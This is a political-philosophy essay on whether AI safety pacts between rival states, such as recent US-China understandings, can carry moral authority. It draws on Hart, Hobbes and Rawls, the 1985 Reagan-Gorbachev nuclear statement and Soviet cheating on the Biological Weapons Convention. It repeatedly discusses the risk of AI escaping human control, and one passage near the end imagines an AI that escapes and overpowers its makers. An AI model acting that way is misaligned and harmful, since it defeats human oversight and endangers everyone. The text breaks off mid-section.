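# Thin survival morality as the shared basis of interstate AI safety pacts

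## Survival pacts and the question of legitimacy

A survival pact is an agreement that states justify as a way to avoid a catastrophe that would harm all of them. The familiar examples come from the Cold War, when governments armed to destroy each other also signed agreements meant to keep that from happening. In the 2020s governments began to make similar agreements about artificial intelligence. Survival pacts raise an old question in political philosophy about whether parties who share little except a wish to stay alive can owe each other anything, or merely have good reason to comply.

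The main current case is the United States, which elects its government, and China, a one-party state. They disagree about rights, democracy and what a good society looks like, but in September 2026 their presidents, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the official Chinese list of results, lists the AI items seventh. The two governments also promised faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

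It is hard to say exactly what the two sides agree on. The Chinese list mentions only "risks and benefits related to AI". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, spoke in November of guarding against shared risks, and in the same speech warned that American and Chinese interests "will not always coincide", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Even a shared phrase would not prove that they agree. After an earlier summit in May, both governments announced that they had agreed on "strategic stability", but *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compared the two official accounts and concluded that the governments did not mean the same thing by it.

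### Three things a shared interest can mean

Two neighbours who cannot stand each other would still work together to put out a fire in the wall between their halves of a semi-detached house. Each wants to save his own half, so neither needs to care what becomes of the other. Only a fire that could not spread from one half to the other would show whether they do care. A neighbour who called the fire brigade when his own half was safe would have to think that the other man's survival matters too.

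Governments that announce a shared interest in survival could mean any of these. Each may want its own country to survive, which is compatible with hoping that the other does not. They may have noticed that one outcome, such as no AI system escaping human control, serves both of them. Or each may hold that deaths on the other side count as a reason for restraint, even when its own people are safe. All of them can sign the same sentence, so the wording of a pact is weak evidence about which one is true. What a government does when it could make itself safe alone is better evidence. (There is a further ambiguity in "survival". A government may have in mind regime survival, meaning its own continued rule, more than the lives of its people.)

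In *The Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant made fun of the idea that wanting the same thing amounts to agreement. In his story, King Francis I of France assures the Emperor Charles V that "What my brother Charles wishes that I wish also", and both of them want Milan. Everyone wants happiness, Kant argued, but that does not make the desire for it a universal moral law. Each person wants his own happiness, and a law telling everyone to pursue it would set them against one another.

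A shared wish for national survival can also set governments against each other. If each believes that it is safe only while it leads in AI, they want the same thing but only one can have it, as when Francis I and Charles V both wanted Milan. Trump gave a somewhat similar reason in September for his reluctance to add new guardrails, saying that he wanted to preserve US leadership, The Straits Times reported.

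Both sides can enjoy the benefits of keeping AI under human control, whereas only one could have Milan. But Kant argued that even if all rational beings agreed completely about what they wanted and how to get it, their unanimity "would be only contingent". It would yield advice on how to satisfy wants they happened to have, not a law, which for Kant must bind people whatever they want.

That standard is very demanding, and a survival pact may not have to meet it. Few wants are as steady as the wish to go on living. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought it steady enough to explain why every society needs certain basic rules, which he called the minimum content of natural law. But a pact's terms, such as admitting to an embarrassing accident or giving up a weapon, serve that wish only some of the time.

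### Reasons, rules and the right to rule

Philosophers now draw a similar distinction to Kant's between prudential and moral reasons. A prudential reason comes from the agent's own interests. A driver who slows down outside a school because of the speed camera has a prudential reason. If she slows down because a child might run out, her reason is moral, and she would still have it without the camera.

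Thin morality consists of the few moral demands that people of very different cultures and regimes recognise. A tourist who sees a man holding a child's head under water, for example, does not need to know the local customs to see that it is wrong. Thick morality is the full moral outlook of a particular society, with its own history, ideals and vocabulary. It covers questions such as what grown children owe their ageing parents, which a family in Naples may answer differently from a family in Stockholm. The survival norm is the claim that catastrophe on the scale of a whole society or of humanity must be avoided. It looks like an obvious candidate for thin morality, although the political theorist Michael Walzer would add that each society reaches it from inside its own thick morality.

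Authority involves a further kind of reason, called a content-independent reason. This is a reason to follow a rule or ruling because of where it comes from, whatever one thinks of its content. For example, a footballer who is shown a red card walks off because the referee has sent him off, even though he is sure that the referee saw it wrong.

The wish to survive does not easily supply content-independent reasons to follow a rule. Suppose a rule required Washington and Beijing each to report every serious AI accident within a day. A government that cares only about survival has reason to report an accident that could spread. It has much less reason to report one that it has already contained and would rather hide, unless it fears that the other side will find out and stop reporting too. A content-independent reason would apply equally to both reports.

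Whether a pact can supply such reasons is a question about its legitimacy, and the word has two senses. An institution has normative legitimacy if it really has the right to make rules and seek compliance with them. It has sociological legitimacy if people widely believe that it has that right. Suppose a man in a yellow vest directs cars into a field at a village fair, and every driver obeys him although nobody appointed him. He has only sociological legitimacy. The organisers did appoint a steward, but the drivers ignore her because she forgot her vest, so she has only normative legitimacy. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) complain that Thomas Franck's *The Power of Legitimacy Among Nations*, a book they otherwise admire, blurs the two senses.

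The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of International Law* distinguishes weaker and stronger senses of normative legitimacy. In a weak sense, a body of international law is legitimate if it gives states prudential or moral reasons to set it up, preserve it or leave it alone. Almost any sensible survival pact is legitimate in this sense, because staying alive is a reason to preserve it. In the stronger sense, legitimacy is a right to rule, which means that those subject to the law have a moral obligation to comply that does not depend on the law's content, though other considerations can outweigh it. A survival pact's legitimacy is in doubt in this stronger sense.

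This standard of legitimacy may also be too strong. Buchanan and Keohane object that philosophers have modelled legitimacy on the state, and so have included in it a duty to obey every rule, a right to use force and a right to exclude competitors. They propose a less demanding standard for international bodies, which seldom coerce anyone.

Both governments agreed to the pact, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives consent only a limited role in explaining why treaties bind. A state's consent to a treaty that required human rights abuses would not create even a presumption that the treaty binds, and many governments that consent to treaties lack the consent of their own people. A treaty between two parties may also be more like a promise than a government, in which case a signatory could be bound to keep its word even though nobody has a right to rule it.

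### Rawls's two kinds of agreement

The usual vocabulary for agreements between people who disagree deeply comes from the American philosopher John Rawls. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), Rawls asked how a democracy can remain stable for generations when its citizens disagree about religion and the purpose of life. He thought it needed something firmer than a modus vivendi, a settlement that each side keeps only while its interests and the balance of power favor doing so.

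Rawls illustrates a modus vivendi with a treaty between two states whose aims conflict. Prudent negotiators draft the terms so that both states know neither would gain by breaking them. Each then complies out of self-interest, which for Rawls includes keeping a reputation for honouring treaties, so a modus vivendi is less fragile than it sounds. But each state remains ready to pursue its goals at the other's expense, and may do so if conditions change.

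In an overlapping consensus, the parties accept the same moral principles, each on moral grounds drawn from its own outlook. Rawls imagines a believer whose faith leads to toleration, a liberal who follows Kant or John Stuart Mill, and a third person who accepts the political principles on their own merits, without deriving them from any wider doctrine. Because they hold these principles for moral reasons, they will go on supporting them even if their own group becomes strong enough to ignore the others.

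Rawls uses that last feature as a test, and his example of failure is the Catholics and Protestants of the sixteenth century. Both faiths held that a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and repress heresy. Each side could accept toleration where neither was able to win, but would have dropped it once dominant, so their toleration was a modus vivendi. However, Sala (2018) points out in *Introduction* that Rawls allowed that a modus vivendi could develop into an overlapping consensus.

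### Why a survival pact fits neither description

The same test gives an odd result for a survival pact. If one side pulls far ahead of the other, it still does not want to lose control of its own AI systems. Its support for the pact's aim therefore survives the kind of shift in power that would have ended toleration, and to that extent the pact behaves like an overlapping consensus. Yet both sides may support it from pure self-interest, which Rawls's definition excludes. In the religious case, stability was good evidence of moral commitment, because a winner without that commitment had every reason to press its advantage. Stability is much weaker evidence when winner and loser would die in the same disaster.

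The terms of a pact are less secure than its aim. A government with a long lead may decide that it can manage the danger alone and no longer needs reports or joint tests. Bessent nearly conceded this in May 2026. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that he did not think there would be AI talks with China if China were leading, and that he expected to put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the rules before taking them to the world. If he was right, the talks themselves depend on who is ahead, much as toleration did.

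A good deal turns on which catastrophe the parties have in mind, and pacts about AI name several:

- Loss of human control means that AI systems act in ways that nobody can correct or stop. Xi called for AI to remain under human control when he met Trump in Shenzhen in November, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported. At its worst this disaster would spare nobody, so self-interest alone gives even the leading power a reason to prevent it.
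- Weapons misuse means that someone uses AI to build or aim a weapon, for example a biological one. China's account of the September talks spoke of jointly preventing the "misuse and abuse" of AI, according to Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*, a phrase broad enough to cover it. An attack of this sort might strike one country and leave the other untouched, like the fire at the far end of the house.
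- Accidental war could begin if a military system misread a signal and no person stepped in. Bessent said after Shenzhen that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Both countries would suffer in such a war, though a government that expected to win it quickly might fear it less.

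The moral side of Rawls's contrast also has problems. An overlapping consensus is an agreement on a conception of justice, which includes an account of persons and of fair cooperation. "AI must not kill us all" includes neither. Rawls also built his conception from ideas already present in the public culture of democracies, and left relations between states for later. He contrasted his starting point with that of Thomas Hobbes, who addressed a society divided by sect and class and appealed to men's fear of death because he saw no other common ground. The governments in Washington and Beijing look much more like Hobbes's audience than Rawls's.

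Some later writers think Rawls was too hard on agreements based on self-interest. In *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational*, Basu (2021) uses formal models of democracy to argue that purely self-interested citizens can have reason to restrain themselves, and to keep doing so as power shifts among them. Her result does not automatically apply to two nuclear powers, which lack the common democratic institutions her citizens live under, but it does show that self-interest need not lead to instability.

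Others keep the name modus vivendi but add a value to it. Fossen (2017) reads the recent theories as giving peace priority over justice, which is roughly the position a defender of survival pacts would want. He also notes that it is unclear how a theory that puts peace first can avoid following Hobbes in endorsing absolute rule, a troubling gap when one of the signatories is authoritarian. John Gray, in a passage that the philosopher Ferrara quotes, goes further and makes a regime's legitimacy depend on "its success in mediating conflicts of values". Gray was writing about regimes, but if his view were extended to pacts, rivals could create a legitimate pact by managing their differences well, without agreeing on justice.

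Gray's proposal shows that a pact's moral basis and its authority are separate matters. Practically everyone agrees that famine is terrible, but that agreement gives nobody a right to tax the world. Two merchants who detest each other can still make a contract that binds them both. Any survival pact therefore raises two questions. The first is whether the parties share a value, which each would honour even if it could make itself safe alone, or merely have interests that coincide. The second is whether that common ground gives anyone a right to be obeyed.

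## The 1985 statement on nuclear war: survival as a minimum shared by states

The best-known survival pact of the Cold War is a single sentence that US President Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, the new leader of the Soviet Union, agreed on in Geneva in November 1985: "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". It did not require either of them to give up any missiles. But two hostile governments have rarely stated the survival norm together so plainly, so if such governments share a value, there should be some sign of it in this case.

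### How the two leaders came to agree

Reagan had been using the sentence for three years, at first to answer antinuclear protesters while his government was rearming. He used it in a radio address in April 1982, telling people who protested against nuclear war "I'm with you" (Reagan Library, 1982). He then argued for more weapons. He said that a balance of power had kept the peace for 37 years, but that the United States had held back its forces in the 1970s while the Soviet Union built up, and that a nuclear freeze would lock in America's disadvantage. Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* discusses the new language alongside the administration's worry about the antinuclear movement. That spring the administration also approved defence plans that included a strategy for fighting a nuclear war, according to the Wilson Center.

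Gorbachev took office in March 1985 and wrote to Reagan within two weeks. He named a common interest, "not to let things come to the outbreak of nuclear war", as the National Security Archive's *To the Geneva Summit* (2005) records. When they met in November, their agendas were so far apart that nobody had drafted a final statement.

In their first private talk, Gorbachev asked for a "formula" that would give some impetus to the larger negotiations, and warned that people would call them both irresponsible if they went home with nothing. According to the American notes in the Reagan Library's *Geneva Meeting Memoranda of Conversation* (2026), he also insisted that the two countries shared more than the fear of mutual destruction. They had cooperated before, on trade and culture, without changing their political systems. At dinner that evening, Reagan said that all the peoples of the world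 would unite if they learned that aliens were approaching on Halley's Comet to attack the Earth.

The next night, the American diplomat Rozanne Ridgway and her Soviet counterpart, Aleksandr Bessmertnykh, negotiated the wording of a joint statement until about six in the morning, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The famous sentence appears in a short paragraph on security (Reagan Library, 1985). In the same paragraph, the two governments recognised that any conflict between them, even without nuclear weapons, could be catastrophic, and promised not to seek military superiority.

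Even this sentence may have meant slightly different things in Washington and Moscow. When the Soviet parliament, the Supreme Soviet, endorsed the summit, its resolution described the agreement as holding that nuclear war must never be "unleashed", according to a translation held by DTIC, a US military archive. To unleash a war is to start it, but the English wording says "fought", which, read strictly, also rules out retaliation, the basis of both countries' defence.

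The larger quarrel at Geneva was over the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's programme to build a shield against missiles. Gorbachev argued that no shield could stop a full attack, but that one might stop the few missiles left to a country that had already been struck. A shield would therefore be most useful to whoever struck first. Reagan believed it would free people from the fear of missiles, and offered to share the results of the research. Neither persuaded the other. The National Security Archive notes that, back home, Gorbachev stressed the sentence about nuclear war and played down the quarrel, while Reagan presented the summit as a victory in which he had refused to give up SDI.

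### What each government went on doing

In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed to abolish all nuclear weapons by the year 2000. He saw the plan as a bold way to restart talks. According to the National Security Archive, however, the officials who drafted it thought the chance of American acceptance was close to zero and wanted the propaganda points. One general recalled that Marshal Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff, reasoned that the Soviet side could exploit its lead in conventional weapons if the Americans did accept. The United States carried on with SDI, but the two countries still signed the INF Treaty in 1987, which eliminated a whole class of missiles, and the START Treaty in 1991, which committed them to cut their long-range arsenals.

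In January 2022 the leaders of the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, the five nuclear powers recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, jointly repeated the sentence. The European Leadership Network's *Impact case study* reports that China had called for such a statement for years and that Russia said it had asked Trump for one in 2018. Britain and France were reluctant. According to the European Leadership Network's *What is the Reagan-Gorbachev Formula?*, their diplomats argued in private that the sentence was already implicit in their policy, or that it would bring pressure for changes they did not want. These two objections are hard to reconcile. The five governments eventually agreed to the sentence, adding that nuclear weapons should meanwhile "serve defensive purposes, deter aggression, and prevent war".

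Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and within days President Putin put his nuclear forces on special alert. In 2023 he suspended Russia's part in New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range weapons. The treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor, according to Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals*. China had about 350 warheads when it joined the 2022 statement and now has around 620. Britain had raised the ceiling on its stockpile less than a year before the statement. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that all nine nuclear-armed states, including the five that made the statement, kept modernising their arsenals in 2025.

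Strictly speaking, nobody broke the pledge, since nobody fought a nuclear war. The European Leadership Network, which lobbied hard for the 2022 statement, thinks the 1985 original helped make the INF and START treaties possible. But since the same words led to no such treaties after 2022, something else probably mattered more in the 1980s, such as Gorbachev's willingness to make concessions, which Reagan sensed at Geneva.

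### Hart's argument from survival

H. L. A. Hart makes the best case that survival can support real rules. His case matters here because the 1985 sentence did so little by itself that one might doubt it expresses a moral demand at all. In chapter IX of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart asks whether law must have any particular moral content. The classical theory of natural law held that it must, because human beings have a proper end that reason can discover. For Aristotle that end included the cultivation of the intellect, and for Aquinas the knowledge of God. Hart thought these ends too debatable to serve as a basis, so he followed Hobbes and David Hume in relying on survival instead.

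Hart treated it as a contingent fact that most people, most of the time, want to go on living, not as an aim that nature assigns them. But the wish is so fundamental that words such as "danger", "harm" and "cure" would lose their sense without it. Anyone who asks how people should live together has already assumed that they intend to live. Hart writes that the concern is with "social arrangements for continued existence, not with those of a suicide ...".

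To this aim he adds five facts about people and their world, so obvious that he calls them truisms:

- Human vulnerability: people can easily kill and injure one another, so they need rules against violence. Without those, Hart asks, what would be the point of any others?
- Approximate equality: nobody is strong enough to dominate everyone else alone for long, because even the strongest must sleep. Everyone therefore has something to gain from mutual restraint.
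- Limited altruism: people are neither devils nor angels. Angels would not need the rules, and devils would not keep them.
- Limited resources: food and shelter are scarce, and nobody can raise a crop if anyone may walk in and take it. People need some form of property. Since they also divide their labour and trade, they need promises that bind.
- Limited understanding and strength of will: most people can see what they gain from the rules, but some will cheat. Sanctions protect those who would obey willingly from those who would exploit them.

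Hart concludes that any society whose members aim to survive must have rules on violence, property and promises, which he calls the minimum content of natural law. The truisms behind this conclusion give people who want to live a reason to have the rules. Such a reason differs from a cause of law-keeping. Psychologists might find that no society can keep its laws unless it feeds its infants in a certain way, but nobody obeys the law for that reason. The reason the truisms give would lapse if people stopped wanting to live or if the facts changed, so it falls short of what Kant wanted from a moral law. It is still much more than a coincidence of wishes, because every society faces the same facts.

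### Whether the truisms hold for states

Hart points out that if human beings grew shells, as some animals do, one obvious reason for the commandment against killing would disappear. Large states used to have somewhat similar protection in their size and their distance from their enemies. Spinoza observed in the seventeenth century that a state can guard itself against conquest as a lone man cannot, since a man has to sleep. Long-range missiles took this protection away from the superpowers. SDI was an attempt to restore it, and Gorbachev objected, in effect, that only one of the two would be protected. On Hart's reasoning he was right to worry, because a country that nobody could hurt would lose its main prudential reason for restraint.

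Hart acknowledges that approximate equality does not hold between states. They have differed so much in strength that organised sanctions have been impossible, and international law has kept to matters that powerful states did not think vital. He wrote that it "remains to be seen" how far atomic weapons, "when available to all", would redress the balance and lead to something closer to criminal law.

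Sixty-five years later there is a partial answer. Nuclear weapons did create a rough equality between the United States and the much poorer Soviet Union, since each could destroy the other. But they never became available to all, and the governments that had them worked to stop them from spreading. In the Geneva statement, Reagan and Gorbachev reaffirmed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and called for more countries to join. The equality therefore exists only among a few states, and nothing like criminal law has followed. By promising not to seek military superiority, the two sides tried to maintain by agreement the rough equality that Hart's individuals have by nature, and the promise depended on each side's willingness to keep it.

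This also weakens the case for sanctions. *The Question To Be Faced Is One of Fact* (Bisogni, 2021) shows how Hart adapts his argument to international law, where a threat of force may not deter a very powerful state and may backfire on whoever makes it. *International Legal Norms* (Doomen, 2012) notes that each permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto measures against itself. These are the same five countries that made the 2022 statement, so if one of them prepared for a nuclear war, no court or council could stop it.

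Hart may have exaggerated the contrast with domestic law. Payandeh (2010), in *The Concept of International Law in the Jurisprudence of H.L.A. Hart*, objects that Hart compares international law with criminal and private law but overlooks constitutional law. A government that loses a case in its own supreme court usually obeys, although the court has no army to enforce the ruling. This objection is stronger for treaties that set up courts or give their members settled habits of compliance than for the 1985 statement, a sentence agreed overnight that no court had the power to apply.

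Limited altruism seems to fit governments fairly well, though nuclear deterrence complicates this. Gorbachev told Reagan that his country felt no enmity towards Americans, and few governments want to exterminate foreigners for its own sake. But a country whose cities are already in ruins gains nothing by destroying the enemy's, yet it must persuade the enemy beforehand that it would. Hart thought that rules would be impossible among devils "prepared to destroy, reckless of the cost to themselves", and nuclear powers keep the peace partly by convincing one another that they would behave like such devils after a nuclear attack.

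Territory and treaties play roles among states similar to those of scarce resources and promises among people. Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar of international relations, developed this parallel in *The Anarchical Society* (1977). Drawing on Hart, he held that every society pursues three elementary goals: some security against violence, some assurance that people will keep their promises, and some stability in who possesses what. He found that states pursue all three by limiting war, treating treaties as binding, and recognizing one another's sovereignty. *What Makes a Social Order Primitive?* (Lefkowitz, 2017) suggests a similar reading of Hart, in which a well-functioning international order restrains violence, theft and fraud between states.

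The nuclear statement covers only a small part of Bull's minimum, because it addresses one form of violence and leaves out territory. Russia could try to seize its neighbour's land, a clear breach of the rule on possession, without contradicting the sentence it had just repeated. Bull also noticed that states do not put peace first. They have often gone to war to preserve their independence or the balance of power, and have sometimes partitioned a weaker country to keep the system in order, as Poland's neighbours did in the eighteenth century.

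### Hobbes on peace between sovereigns

Thomas Hobbes had argued from survival to peace three centuries before Hart. His first law of nature, in *Leviathan* (1651), is that everyone ought to seek peace as far as he has hope of obtaining it, and may use every advantage of war when he has no such hope. Doomen points out that Hobbes and Hart are close here, since both start from people who are roughly equal and ask what such people have reason to do. For Hobbes, the laws of nature are conclusions about how to stay alive, and they become laws in the proper sense only once a sovereign enforces them.

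States have no sovereign above them. Hobbes compared kings to gladiators, with their weapons pointing and their eyes fixed on one another. He thought individuals in the same position should submit to a ruler at once, but he did not call for a world government because he thought this condition caused less misery among states than among individuals. A king who arms his frontier lets his subjects go on farming and trading, while individuals at war with everyone have nobody to protect them as they work.

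The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier argued in *The Logic of Leviathan* (1969) that nuclear weapons remove this difference. Missiles fly over the forts, so a ruler can no longer promise his subjects safety behind them. Nuclear powers are also equal in the way Hobbes thought individuals were, because even the weakest can kill the strongest. The more these weapons spread, the more closely relations between states resemble Hobbes's state of nature.

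If Gauthier is right, Hobbes's own reasoning points towards a common power over the nuclear states. Reagan and Gorbachev drew a much more modest conclusion, keeping their arsenals and agreeing to keep talking. This fits Hobbes's first law of nature rather well, because they sought peace as far as they had hope of it and kept the advantages of war in case they were disappointed.

Their caution has some merit. Hobbes's individuals attack partly from fear, because whoever waits may not live to hit back, but a country with missiles hidden in submarines can wait and still retaliate. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war in the four decades since Geneva, and farming has continued in the nuclear states. Gauthier was right about how much a war would now destroy, but the pressure to strike first seems weaker than in the state of nature, at least while both sides can retaliate. That pressure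 would return if one side had a missile shield that worked.

### A danger that no state controls

Hart and Hobbes both wrote about dangers that people pose to each other, while Reagan's aliens were an outside threat that former enemies would face together. An AI system that has escaped human control would be a little like the aliens, except that one of the threatened countries would have built it.

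States are also all vulnerable to a loss of control over AI, but this danger calls for different rules. Somebody has to order a nuclear war, so a president can honour the Geneva sentence by never giving the order. Pledges to keep human beings in charge of nuclear launches are meant to preserve that. A loss of control can happen without an order, so a government can guard against it only by taking care, which might mean testing a system properly, limiting what it can reach or stopping work on it in time. Hart noted that the basic rules of law are mostly prohibitions. Duties of care are harder to write down than prohibitions, and rivals can less easily see whether anyone is neglecting them.

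A weaker country with a dangerous AI system could cause the disaster just as surely as a stronger one. This makes countries more equal in that respect and gives the leader in AI a reason to bargain with those it could otherwise ignore. But equality between human beings and the system itself might vanish. Hart imagined men "immensely stronger than others and better able to dispense with rest", who would have little to gain from mutual restraint, and he treated the idea as a fantasy. Hobbes wrote in *De Cive*, in a passage Doomen quotes, that a man too strong for all the others together to resist would have had no cause to give up his natural right. An AI system that needed no rest and could escape and overpower its makers would fit both descriptions. The minimum content of natural law would give such a system no reason to spare anyone, and could only guide what states do among themselves before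 one exists.

Agreement on the facts is also harder to reach for AI. By 1985 both superpowers had tested hundreds of nuclear weapons and knew what they did, whereas the danger that an AI system might escape control is a forecast. Two governments that share the aim of survival can still disagree about the rule because one of them thinks the danger is remote. AI also brings in money and military advantage every day, while a missile in its silo earns nothing, so governments are more tempted to cut corners on AI safety than Reagan and Gorbachev were to launch a war.

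### Fuller's objection

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought Hart was wrong to start from survival. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), he doubted Hart's claim that most people want to survive even at the cost of hideous misery. He also cited Aquinas's remark that if a captain's highest duty were to preserve his ship, he would keep it in port forever. Fuller proposed that the core of natural law was instead to keep open the channels through which people tell one another what they perceive, feel and desire.

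The Cold War partly supports Fuller's view. Anti-communists who said "better dead than red" valued something above survival, and so, less openly, did both governments. Each accepted some risk of annihilation to protect its way of life, although surrender would have removed much of that risk. The Geneva summit also fits Fuller's stress on communication. Reagan told Gorbachev that people got into trouble when they talked about each other, not when they talked to each other, and much of the joint statement concerns regular meetings, student exchanges and new consulates.

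Hart, however, needs survival only to be a condition for pursuing other aims, not the highest aim. A captain sails to reach a port, but he must stay afloat to get there. Two captains with different destinations can still agree about lifeboats and lights at night. This is an advantage of Hart's starting point for rivals like Washington and Moscow, which disagreed about nearly every higher aim. It could also accommodate Fuller's principle, since enemies who cannot talk are more likely to start a war by mistake.

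Fuller's objection does count against the stronger claim that avoiding catastrophe must outweigh everything else. A government may sincerely accept the survival norm and still think that national independence, or the rule of its party, is worth a one per cent risk of disaster. Hart's argument cannot show that such a government is wrong, because he set out to find what any society needs, which does not include a figure for acceptable risk.

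### Whom the minimum protects, and why states accept it

Hart put two limits on his argument. One is that a society can survive without protecting everyone in it. It must offer the benefits of mutual restraint to enough people to keep the system going, and can use their support to hold down the rest. He mentions slave-owning societies, Nazi Germany and South Africa. He says such a system may give the oppressed no reason to be loyal and leave them with "only things to fear".

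The same can happen between states. Gorbachev told Reagan about a slogan of the time, that the world did not belong only to the two of them. Their governments had avoided fighting each other while arming opposite sides in other people's wars, and Soviet troops stayed in Afghanistan for more than three years after the summit. Lefkowitz likewise notes that the order he describes did not restrain violence between states and their colonies. A pact between nuclear powers has to satisfy those who could wreck it, and Ukraine was no longer one of them after it gave up the Soviet warheads on its soil in the 1990s. The survival norm may be stated in terms of humanity, but a stable pact can leave out most of humanity, and the people it leaves out have little reason to accept that it has any right to rule them.

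Hart's other limit is that people may accept a legal system voluntarily without thinking themselves morally bound by it. They may act from long-term interest, concern for others or habit, or because everyone else does. Some may even decide that they morally ought not to accept the system, yet continue to accept it. Hart thinks that a system is most stable when people feel morally bound by it, but it can exist even when they don't.

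Both superpowers accepted the sentence, but this does not reveal why, since fear for their own countries would have led them to accept the same wording. Each side drew moral language from its own tradition. The Supreme Soviet praised Gorbachev's "Leninist" foreign policy and declared that mankind faced a choice between survival and destruction. Reagan cited the Bible on everyone being "of one blood", and there are signs that he meant it. According to the National Security Archive, Gorbachev left Geneva believing that SDI was rooted in Reagan's abhorrence of nuclear war.

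Neither superpower ever became able to make itself safe alone, which would have revealed its motives. A working missile shield would have brought the United States closer to that ability. Reagan's offer to share the technology suggests that he cared about more than American survival, but nobody learned whether he or his successors would have kept his word, because Gorbachev did not press him to put the offer in writing. Jack Matlock, who advised Reagan at the summit, later called that a "strategic error".

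Gorbachev had some reason not to rely on the offer. Hart's minimum content includes a rule that promises are binding, because people who cooperate over time need one. But a government that accepted the rule out of self-interest might still break a particular promise when doing so was to its advantage. Hobbes attributed this objection to a character he called the Foole.

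## The Biological Weapons Convention: whether a self-interested promise binds

In chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes's Foole asks why anyone should keep a promise when breaking it would benefit them more. The largest modern example of such a breach is the Soviet Union, which signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and secretly developed the banned weapons for the rest of its existence. If rivals bring only self-interest to a survival pact, that self-interest has to give them a reason to keep their word even when nobody can check.

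### A ban without inspectors

Under the Biological Weapons Convention (1972), member states promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins in types or amounts that have no peaceful justification, or any weapon for delivering them. The treaty took effect in March 1975 and gave members that already had stocks nine months to destroy them or turn them to peaceful use. The preamble gives moral grounds for the ban, including that the use of such weapons would be "repugnant to the conscience of mankind". As written, the convention therefore rests on thin morality as well as fear.

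Whether the convention bans a biological agent depends on the purpose for holding it, which inspectors would have found hard to judge. A state may keep a flask of anthrax to develop vaccines but not to make weapons. The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) considered peaceful and military research on disease "virtually indistinguishable", since both involve finding out, for example, how large a dose infects someone.

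Britain's original draft nevertheless included on-site inspection and a ban on research. American and Soviet negotiators removed both, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). France abstained when the UN General Assembly voted on the text in December 1971, partly because it thought the controls inadequate. China, which had taken no part in the negotiations, called the treaty a "sham", according to a history the U.S. Department of State published under the treaty's name.

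The United States had less reason to insist on inspectors than one might expect. President Nixon had unilaterally renounced biological weapons in November 1969, so he gave up little by accepting an unverified Soviet promise. His officials also doubted that the weapons were much use in war. The Soviet Union had long refused to admit foreign inspectors. Instead of inspections, the treaty has a complaints procedure that lets a member who suspects another of cheating take its evidence to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

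The Soviet Union also served as one of the treaty's three depositaries, with the United States and Britain, while it was breaking the treaty. A depositary keeps the documents by which countries join and tells the other members who has joined. The job is clerical and carries no enforcement power.

### The Soviet programme

At the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the convention, the Central Committee of its Communist Party approved a massive expansion of the country's biological weapons programme. The Soviet government was therefore already planning to break its promise when it signed, rather than deciding to break it later because it had become inconvenient.

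*The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), calls the program by far the largest of its kind that any nation has undertaken. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight of the plants were ready to begin making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. The history that Leitenberg wrote with Raymond Zilinskas puts the staff at about 65,000, while FAS gives 25,000 to 32,000 people and about 10,000 more in Defence Ministry laboratories. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, which was presented as a civilian drug agency. Its former deputy chief, Ken Alibek, later defected and described the program in *Biohazard*.

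In April 1979 people in the south of Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million, began to die of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated the hospital records. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, reconstructed the outbreak from gravestones, pathologists' notes, interviews with families and a list of the dead that the Russian government had used to pay compensation. They identified 66 people who died and 11 who survived.

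Meselson and colleagues then mapped where 66 of these patients had probably spent their days in the first week of April. Sixty fell within a narrow strip, about four kilometres long, from a military microbiology facility to the southern edge of the city. Sheep and cattle had died in six villages farther along the same line. The wind had blown in that direction on Monday 2 April and seldom did again that month. Bad meat would not have spread the disease in a straight line downwind, and they concluded that spores had escaped from the facility. Alibek told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system.

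Even so, the story about the meat lasted for years. Soviet doctors presented it in the United States in 1988, and some of the scientists who later disproved it found it plausible at the time, though they wanted more evidence.

The wider secret began to come out in October 1989, when the director of one of the main laboratories defected to Britain. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed Moscow as many as fifteen times to close the programme. Gorbachev, who had asked Reagan at Geneva for a formula against nuclear war, repeatedly denied that the programme existed. Leitenberg writes that Politburo documents show "with absolute certainty" that Gorbachev knew about it.

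In 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted under American pressure that the programme had existed and continued until that March. He promised to abolish it, but the officers who had run it kept their posts. Russia also agreed to open its military laboratories to American and British visitors, then let the talks about access drag on until they ended in 1996. According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016), the government withdrew the admission after Vladimir Putin came to power and said that the Soviet work had always been defensive.

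### What Soviet officials believed about the Americans

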